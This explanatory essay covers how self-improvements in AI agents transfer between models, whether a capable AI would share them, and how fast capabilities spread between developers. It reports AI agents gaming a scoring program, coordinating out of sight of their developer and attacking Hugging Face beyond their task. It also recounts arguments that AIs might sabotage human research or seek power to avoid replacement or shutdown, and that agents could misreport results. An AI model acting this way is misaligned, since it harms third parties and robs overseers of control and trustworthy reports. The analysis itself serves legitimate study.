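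Improvements mostly carried over in other experiments too. The best agent that Weng and colleagues produced beat its starting version on every GPT and Claude model they tried. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised the scores of all five other models it was moved to by 2.3 to 10.1 points, and models from other families gained more than those from the GPT family. But *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on a different mix of tasks and found that the choice of model can affect how reliable an evolved scaffold is.

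Knowledge, as well as code, can move between models. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the agents fixed. Each agent starts afresh, reads guidance from a shared knowledge base, attempts one task and posts what it tried and found to a forum. Other agents reply with evidence for or against. A second forum is used to find lessons that recur across tasks, and a model condenses those that hold up into short guides for the next generation of agents.

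Wang and colleagues ran this for ten generations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and separately with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They then froze both knowledge bases and gave each model 20 new tasks that both models had failed in a preliminary attempt. The test therefore measures whether the improvements carry over to new tasks and, in half the cases, also to a different model.

| Tasks | Model | No shared knowledge | GPT's knowledge | Haiku's knowledge |
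|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

Each model did better with the other's knowledge than with none. Haiku did as well with GPT's knowledge as with its own on Polyglot, and better on the puzzles. The scores are averages over three runs, and with 20 tasks, one extra task per run is worth five points. GPT's gain from Haiku's knowledge on Polyglot was therefore less than one extra task per run, while Haiku's 15-point gain on the puzzles was three extra tasks per run.

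Self-improvements usually work somewhat better on the model they were developed on. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) swapped learned skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash while keeping the scaffold the same. Each model benefited from the other's skills, but skills that had evolved on it helped more. A rival who copies an improvement may therefore get most of the benefit at once but have to adapt it to get the rest.

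### What makes an improvement portable

The improvements that carry over well are written in text or code and don't depend on any one model's quirks. Weng and colleagues found that the changes that had raised their agents' scores were mostly new tools and better workflows rather than prompts worded to suit a particular model. A tool that edits a file by line number, for example, is useful to any model that can call it.

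Improvements written in plain text don't always carry over. *Agentic Harness Engineering* also tested two methods that store lessons as text or feed them into the prompt. The lessons came from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents with these lessons did worse than the starting agent, which had none, and used 11% to 29% more tokens.

A fairly simple remedy is to store general lessons separately from those that apply to only one benchmark. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that does this and loads only the general lessons when run on a new benchmark. After evolving on one of two secure programming benchmarks, it scored 57.1% on the other, BaxBench, compared with 42.9% for the original scaffold. When it evolved on BaxBench instead, the score on the other benchmark rose from 46.7% to 70.0%. A rival method that didn't separate the lessons scored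 below the original scaffold both times.

The scaffold can also determine whether stored experience helps. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) reports tests of a memory method called Memento with the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, in two scaffolds. Memento raised the score on software tasks by 2.9 points in one scaffold but lowered it from 45.8% to 9.5% in the other. Every automatic method in the benchmark made results worse in at least one setting. By contrast, reference notes built with the help of other models improved results in all 24 combinations of model, scaffold and subject. Good notes can evidently transfer between models, but agents don't yet write them reliably.

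Improvements held in weights are the hardest to move between unrelated models, and they can depend on the scaffold too. *CoTrace* (2026) describes models that were trained while their scaffolds evolved. One fine-tuned model solved 35.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with its own scaffold and 24.7% with a generic one. It gave no answer on 155 tasks with the generic scaffold, compared with 64 with its own. Someone who stole only this model's weights and ran them with a generic scaffold would have got much worse performance than its 35.0% score suggests.

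Nearly all the experiments on self-improving agents change scaffolds and leave the weights alone. SWE-bench results give a rough idea of how much that leaves out. After rewriting its scaffold for two weeks, the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 50.0% of the benchmark's tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About a year later, in *SelfSearch*, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 81.7% before its scaffold had evolved. The starting scaffolds and sets of tasks may differ, but most of the gap probably comes from better models. Good evidence that scaffolds and notes can spread therefore covers only the smaller, more easily copied part of what makes an AI capable.

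The researchers also decide what the agents share. *Group-Evolving Agents* pools every record automatically, *MetaShare* uses fixed rules to pick which lessons each agent receives, and Wang and colleagues instruct their agents to post what they learned. No agent has a rival or can keep a discovery to itself. These experiments therefore show that sharing can work, but not whether a capable AI with its own goals would choose to share.

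## Would a highly capable AI choose to share its improvements?

A highly capable AI with its own goal and some control over its discoveries could sell an improvement, give it away or keep it secret. The main argument for selling is that even a very capable AI gains more from trade than from working alone. The main argument for secrecy is that a more capable system with a different goal is a rival, and this may apply even to an AI's own successors.

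### The economic case for trade

J. Storrs Hall based his picture of a collective takeoff on a calculation in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He asked how an AI about as capable as one human should use its resources to improve. He estimated that 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers and that 1% of those, or 30,000 people, worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved AI as fast as computer chips improved under Moore's law. Each researcher's share of that yearly improvement came to 0.00002.

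On these figures, AI improves at a continuous rate of 60% a year (30,000 × 0.00002 = 0.6), which doubles its performance about every 14 months. A lone AI that does the work of one researcher and works only on itself would improve by 0.002% a year and take about 35,000 years to double its performance. Hall thought even this was too generous, because an AI has to pay for hardware and power like any other business. He guessed that it could reinvest about 10% of its resources, which would make its progress ten times slower.

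In Hall's example, such an AI would do far better to hire itself out as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It would then benefit from the work of everyone who improves computers. An AI that was good at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy its software.

Hall argued that an AI the size of 30,000 researchers could match the market by its own efforts only if the rest of the world made no progress. Cheap AI labour speeds up everyone else's research too, so the break-even point keeps moving. For example, Intel would get better at making chips just as the AI might. He added that his conclusion holds even if his estimates are far off. If 300 researchers could do the work of the 30,000, an AI that reinvested everything would still improve by only about 0.2% a year on its own.

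Hall's estimate of 5 billion human equivalents after a decade comes from an example that he called fanciful. The 30,000 researchers hand over their jobs to 30,000 AIs and use their salaries to rent servers for them. Cheaper hardware raises the effective number of AIs at 60% a year, and better software adds about the same again. After t years the number is

N = 30,000 × e^(1.2t),

which grows 3.3-fold every year and reaches about 4.9 billion after ten. Hall considered this an upper limit, because growth usually slows down and the slowest-improving component tends to hold back the rest.

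Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, had already given another reason for an AI to want other AIs around. Every learner needs assumptions about what it is likely to find. A single mind, however fast and long-lived, might get stuck with assumptions that keep it from better ideas. A scientific community can try many sets of assumptions until one fits. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This view is consistent with the experiments in which agents scored higher when they pooled their discoveries.

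The trade argument is a stronger reason for an AI to buy improvements than to sell them. An AI that sells accounting services can keep the software that makes it good at accounting, just as a company can sell a drink without publishing the recipe. The argument gives an AI reason to sell an improvement only if improvements are its product or a buyer offers more than secrecy is worth.

The argument also assumes that the AI starts small and that others soon have AIs like it. A developer that could run the equivalent of 30,000 researchers, while its rivals still depended on humans, would reach the break-even point before that point moved. Hall thought such a sudden lead was unlikely, partly because he expected AI to become good at programming late. In 2007 he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming has turned out to be one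 of the things AI does best.

### Copies and allies

An AI may have reason to share an improvement even if nobody pays for it. If it wants a certain outcome and doesn't care who brings it about, making another supporter of that outcome more capable serves its goal. It would then benefit from giving the improvement to a copy of itself, or to an ally with the same goal, much as a company benefits from buying better tools for its workers.

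Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that copies would cooperate so easily. Training normally rewards a system for its own actions, because rewarding it for another system's actions would teach it very little. An AI trained to make paper clips may therefore learn to care only about the paper clips it makes itself. A copy of it would care only about its own, and the two would compete for metal. Whether copies are allies depends on whether each wants an outcome regardless of who produces it, or wants to produce it itself.

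### Why an AI might fear its own successors

Salib, a law professor, starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers humans. That argument combines Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the claim that alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue the goal one intends, is hard. He argues that the same reasoning applies when the creator is an AI, so an AI that builds a more capable AI takes the same risk. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that it would act as if it did.

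He makes three claims:

- An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors.
- AIs that recognise this danger are more likely to arise than AIs that don't.
- AIs that wanted to avoid self-improvement could jointly resist it, even under competitive pressure.

An AI seems to have an advantage over humans in passing on its goal, because humans can't write down exactly what they want, whereas the function that rewarded an AI in training is code that it might be able to copy. Salib replies that an AI may not want what its training rewarded. Suppose that a paper-clip AI made its clips by bending metal and came to value the bending. It trains a successor with the same reward function, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees this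 as a waste of metal. The first AI can't copy its real goal either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it cannot interpret.

Researchers have observed simple cases of this. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although it needed only half of them.

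Whether an AI would act on the danger depends on its ability to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor with its own goal. Salib considers every order in which an AI might acquire these three abilities.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Apparent danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Holds back until it has the other two abilities | Low |
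| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then stops when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself as far as possible | High |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as far as possible | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as far as possible | High |

He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because each ability seems to build on the one before. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs an expert's knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goal. Anyone looking for the right way will therefore find many wrong ones first. Humans fit this order too, since most can follow the argument for AI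 risk, few can advance the technology and none has solved alignment.

Salib argues that if one of the other orders were likely, the reason would usually be reassuring. For example, AIs would tend to solve alignment before they could improve themselves only if alignment were the easier problem. In that case, humans could expect to solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI.

This led him to predict that AI progress would plateau at about human level, at least if the AIs could influence it. The prediction is becoming testable because today's models can both explain the risk and do some AI research. So far, the coding agents in the self-improvement experiments have rewritten themselves. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because they were told to do it and nearly always changed their scaffolds rather than their weights.

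A bigger weakness is that someone who recognises a risk may still take it. Many AI developers think their work could end in disaster and continue anyway, partly because they expect a rival to go ahead if they stop. An AI could be in the same position if its developer is going to replace it within months, because refusing to improve wouldn't preserve its goal for long.

Salib thinks AIs could handle such pressure better than humans. They might show each other their code to prove what they intend, and exact copies might be able to predict each other's choices. At first, only a few AIs might be capable of self-improvement, and small groups agree more easily. He suggests they might even sabotage human research, for instance by corrupting data or producing false results that lead to dead ends. They would have a motive that humans lack, because developers stop running obsolete models.

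Salib notes that joint restraint might be stable, because an AI that breaks the agreement creates the danger it wanted to avoid. But checking whether AIs are keeping the agreement would be difficult. If an AI can't find its own goal in its weights, it probably can't find a rival's goal in the rival's weights either, and Salib concedes that reading another AI's code might be a hard problem. If AIs did hold back together, capabilities would also spread less, because none would want to give another the means to break the agreement.

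### An earlier economic model

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a world in which the strong simply take what they want from the weak. Humans have strengths from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources held at strength s. An AI that wants to make paper clips starts at strength 0. Reaching strength y costs it c(y) and lets it take everything from the humans below y, so it chooses y to maximise

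∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

If every increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI goes all the way to y = 1 and takes everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose only goal is power. This specialist would soon be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would use all the resources to become stronger still. The paper-clip AI can foresee that it would then make no paper clips, whereas it can make at least some without the specialist, so it never switches the specialist on.

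The paper-clip AI would, however, switch on an AI that specialises in research, because a research AI can't seize resources and the paper-clip AI can control it by withholding them. The research AI wouldn't create a power specialist either, because it would lose out in the same way. All these AIs would therefore have to get their resources through voluntary trade, as Hall's accountant does.

One objection is that the paper-clip AI could build a power specialist whose goal is to supply it with resources. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished and, because being switched off is irreversible, would keep gathering power in case it was still needed. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly and keep its original goal. If it could, his result fails and the AI again takes everything. Salib considers the model's assumptions open to dispute, and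 designed his own argument not to depend on specialist AIs.

Under the model, an AI might share some abilities and withhold others. But today's capable systems are generalists, and their abilities don't divide neatly into research skills and skills for gaining power. For example, an AI that is good at finding software flaws can repair a company's systems or break into them.

### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

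Many upgrades pose little risk to an AI's goal. The AI could move to faster chips, rent more computing power, or use a better search tool. It could also make copies that do one task and then delete themselves before their goals have much time to drift. Most improvements in the experiments were similarly low-risk because they changed scaffolds rather than weights, although a scaffold can still affect an agent's goal.

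Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he considers it a limited form of self-improvement. People would also have a good chance of noticing an AI that had to build a chip factory. He adds that speed alone might change an AI's priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast would find the physical world painfully slow and would probably start to solve problems differently. This could happen, but an AI that can rent extra servers could speed up in small steps without building a factory.

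An AI with a simple goal might also find its successors easy to align. Humans find alignment hard partly because their values are complicated and vague. An AI that only wanted to maximize one number could state its goal exactly, which would make it easier to test whether a successor had the same one. However, training may well produce a muddle of loosely related goals, as Salib expects. Backups would not fully protect an AI's goal from changing, because a version whose goal had changed would have no reason to restore the old one.

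These replies make self-improvement look safer than Salib and Gans suggest, but they do not make sharing improvements safe. A faster chip would not change the recipient's goal either, so a recipient that was already a rival would become a more capable one.

### When sharing pays

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An AI is deciding whether to give an improvement to another system. With probability a, the other system has the same goal, and sharing is worth B. Otherwise sharing costs the AI L. On average it gains if

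aB > (1 − a)L, or equivalently a > L/(B + L).

If the possible loss is three times the possible benefit (L = 3B), a must be above 0.75. If the recipient pays P regardless of its goal, the condition becomes a > (L − P)/(B + L), and a payment equal to B lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

Secrecy is also worth less if it is unlikely to last. Suppose there is an even chance that the recipient will get the improvement anyway, by imitation or theft. Sharing then makes a difference only half the time, but the AI still receives the full payment, so the threshold drops to 0.25.

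| Possible loss | No payment | Payment of B | Payment of B, and an even chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = B | 0.50 | 0 | No minimum |
| L = 3B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| L = 9B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Much of the disagreement about sharing is about the size of L. If a small lead can grow into control of the world, as Yudkowsky thought possible, an AI could lose everything by helping the wrong system, so it should share only with systems whose goals it is nearly certain about. If Hall is right that every AI will be one trader among many, a single sale can't do much harm, and a modest payment is enough to justify it.

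The AI also has to estimate a, and nobody yet has a reliable way to determine another system's goal. Common origin would be one of the few clues, so an AI would probably trust copies and closely related systems first. Voluntary sharing therefore favours systems with similar goals. More resources would go towards goals that many systems already have, while an AI with an unusual goal would mostly have to trade for what it gets, unless it could merge with others and adopt a compromise goal.

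### A case of unplanned sharing

In July 2026, some AI agents at OpenAI shared information with one another when nobody had asked them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a software store that they all used, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

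Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so these agents looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They shared discoveries and tools, and divided up the work. The agent that had started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents also put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the others.

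About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that were already established on the board and still active, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected the research to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

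Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But they had to rely on AI to analyse most of the records, and they warn that this analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Evidently, capable agents will sometimes share useful techniques on their own initiative, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. Some also took risks for the group, which doesn't fit well with Salib's expectation that a trained AI will usually care about its own results. But the agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with little budget left, and told some that their attempts were already spoiled, so those volunteers may have believed they had little to lose.

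The incident is much weaker evidence about sharing between rivals. About 95% of the agents were copies of one experimental model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They were all taking the same test, and one agent's success did not obviously harm another. In the terms of the illustration, a was high and L was close to zero, so even an AI very wary of rivals might have shared. Training may also explain their behaviour, since an OpenAI researcher noted that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. A better test would use agents from different developers, give them conflicting tasks, and let one find something it could benefit from keeping secret.

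### Improvements that no AI owns

An AI can refuse to share an improvement only if it controls the improvement. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI progress does not require any AI to have this control. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, running tests and collecting user feedback, and AI can take over more and more of them. Better AI then speeds up the research, which produces better AI. He describes recursive improvement in this process as "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

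Drexler imagines a world of AI services that each do a limited job. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world but not the ability to develop AI. Separate development services would improve it, using what they learned from many systems at once. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can collect experience from millions of miles of driving a day and use it to upgrade the cars. Sharing is then a normal part of development, and no car has to decide to do it.

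He expected people to guide this work closely when it produced applications, and more loosely when it produced basic technology such as better algorithms. If he is right, the people and companies that ran the services would decide whether to sell, publish or withhold the resulting improvements, and no AI agent would own them.

Drexler also argued that agents that transform themselves would be harder to build than AI services and would add little value. Developers have since built many general-purpose agents, including some that rewrite their own scaffolds. But his account of who controls improvements still fits the experiments with those agents, because researchers stored every version and often published the code, regardless of what the agents might have preferred.

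As AI agents do more research with less supervision, they could gain more control over which improvements they share. An agent that runs its own experiments could leave a result out of its report or describe a success as a failure, and people who didn't repeat the experiment might never find out.

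## How fast do capabilities spread whatever the AI wants?

An AI that keeps a discovery to itself stays ahead only until others copy the discovery or make it independently. The same is true of a developer that guards its models. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. The value of such a lead depends on how far AI can advance in that time.

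### Routes between developers

The oldest route is publication. Once a paper describes a better training method, any competent team can try it. Bostrom (2017) noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that AI researchers prefer to work where they can publish, because papers build their reputation with future employers. A company that wants the most talented people therefore has to publish some of its ideas, even though this helps its rivals. It may not lose much, since rivals take time to copy an idea and the company can profit from it meanwhile.

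When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run the model the same day or build on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that nobody can undo such a release. A developer can monitor the users of a closed model, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

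Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including what failed, which papers seldom report. These moves help leading developers as well as those behind them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that people also move from developers with little computing power to those with a lot. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

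Distillation, which trains a student model on a rival model's answers, doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But students much smaller than their teacher learn less. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability several-fold. It probably can't replace the large-scale trial and error used to train the best reasoning models, so the student's developer still has to do some itself. The student may also pick up some of its teacher's dispositions.

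Theft could be the fastest route, because stolen weights save a rival both the research and the training. Someone who steals only the training code still has to pay for the training. Thieves have good reason to hide what they took, so comparisons of published models could miss this spread.

Finally, a rival can rediscover an improvement without copying anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before it answered, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that every major laboratory was already publishing research on giving models more time to think. A release also shows rivals that something is possible, which makes them more willing to spend money on it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold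 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. It is hard to tell how much such followers worked out for themselves and how much they inferred from hints.

### Bostrom on leads and openness

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked when the leading AI project could become so powerful that no rival could stop it. He argued that this depends on how far ahead the project is, how quickly its AI improves once takeoff begins, and how quickly its advances spread to others. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader's AI is superintelligent long before the rival's begins to take off. If it lasts ten years, the two takeoffs overlap for nearly all of that time.

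Imitation makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Bostrom warned that this effect could weaken as the lead grows. A follower that is too far behind may not understand the latest methods, or may lack a system that can use them. A very powerful leader could also prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals. And an AI might keep secrets better than a company, whose employees can talk or leave.

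Bostrom wrote in his 2017 article that if every developer had the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers would then be close to the frontier, which would make a singleton less likely and make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Pausing would also be harder. If an otherwise finished AI needed six more months of safety work, a team that did this work might lose its lead to a less careful one.

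Openness could favour either large developers or small ones. In a completely closed race, each team has to make every discovery itself, which gives large teams an advantage more than proportional to their size. If everyone shares their ideas and only one final insight is missing, a small group has a better chance of winning than it would in a closed race. But if hardware is the bottleneck, shared ideas favour whoever has the most chips. So far, hardware has mattered a great deal. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai outside China) combined.

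Bostrom also found no clear answer on diversity. Openness would probably lead to more AIs of similar strength, but developers who share algorithms and code would build AIs that were more alike.

### How far behind are the followers?

The frontier lag is the time between the best system reaching a level of capability and a given group of other systems reaching it. Researchers mostly measure it for open-weight models, which anyone can test. The strongest of these come from China, so the lag for open models is often nearly the same as the lag for Chinese models.

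To measure the lag over several years, researchers need a scale that still works when old benchmarks become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method for estimating a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the models are the test-takers and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

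score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. If k were 0.1, a model eight points weaker would score 31%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so the index can compare two models that took different tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

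In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since the start of 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the measurement for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The method favors open-weight models. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model could pass this test by outscoring the leader in only 5% of the statistical resamples. When the researchers required its central score to exceed the leader's, the lag grew from four months to six.

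The choice of benchmark matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight whose questions are at least partly secret. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers of open models may have practised more on the public tests, or failed to remove all the test questions from their training data. If so, the private figure is closer to the truth, and the lag in everyday work could be longer still.

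Part of the difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Both would make the private lag look longer than it is.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a separate index for hacking skills and reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July AISI had put Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks on a company network. Through most of 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months. These earlier measurements used other tests, so the October result doesn't show that the cyber lag is growing.

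| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter count) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
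| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the history of language models into three eras and found that open models matched each era's first closed model in about half the time it took in the era before. In the current era of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag has been growing since January 2025, when R1 came out.

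Both can be right, because open models can match the first model of a new kind without keeping up with the better models that follow. The two findings also come from different tests. By one count, R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's combined score, an open model took 8.5 months to catch up.

Capabilities also reach ordinary people's computers, though more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

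### What the lag can hide

A short lag between two developers doesn't prove that capabilities spread from one to the other, because two developers that never exchanged an idea could stay the same number of months apart if both kept improving at the same rate. When Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the leading American models in August 2026, the newsletter Interconnects wrote in *GLM-5.3* that the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its job. The company was founded in 2019, and the first GLM model came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. Epoch AI suspects that the lag has stayed fairly stable because the ratio between the developers' computing power has. If so, stopping all copying might change the lag less than a change in the supply of chips would.

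The measurements also start when a model becomes public. Some of Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If a leading company uses a new model for its own research during such a delay, its real lead is longer than the published lag.

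Most of these figures also measure how long ago the leaders could first do what followers can do now, not how long followers will need to reach today's frontier. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. But in the same analysis, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

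Even if the lag in months is measured accurately and stays constant, the gap in capability can grow, because it equals the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. Eight points in four months is two points a month. If AI began to speed up AI research and the frontier advanced three times as fast, at six points a month, followers who stayed four months behind would end up 24 points behind. That is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out nearly 14 months apart.

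The two points a month in the example is a round figure. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or about 1.2 a month. At that pace, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months, which is closer to the stricter lag of six months than to the usual four. A six-month lag equals a gap of 7 points at the measured pace and 21 points at three times that pace.

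Followers might fall further behind. If a training run takes three months, a developer that learned every secret on the day of a release would still be three months late. AI would speed up the followers' research too, but they would have weaker models and could run fewer copies of them. Epoch AI therefore thinks AI-assisted research could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

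If progress at the frontier slowed, however, followers would catch up. Something like this happened in 2024, when OpenAI concentrated on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than much more capable. By December, DeepSeek's open-weight V3 had almost matched GPT-4o on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United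 States in July.

Reuters also quoted conflicting views of how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said that Washington considers it the main reason why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits Epoch AI's estimate better. If distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, and the leaders have ten times as much as the followers, it explains much, but not all, of how followers keep up. The estimate is rough, though, and the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

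A developer can hinder distillation by banning suspicious accounts or by offering its best model only to selected customers. The second measure is more reliable, but it reduces the developer's sales.

### Why a method needs computing power

A developer that obtains a rival's method still needs chips to run experiments that make the method work in its own system, to train a model, and to run enough copies of the model to be useful. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that knowledge from the leaders hasn't spared them most of the work. Some methods also save more computing power in larger training runs, so the same published idea can help a rich developer more than a poor one.

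This is why the United States tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting chips. Export controls limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

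It is too early to see any effect in the measured lag. Chinese companies might smuggle chips to get around the rule, and in the longer run China may make enough good chips itself.

### Staged release

Some developers slow the spread on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to selected organisations that defend software. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the defenders' head start was over, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated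 the model's cyber capabilities highly.

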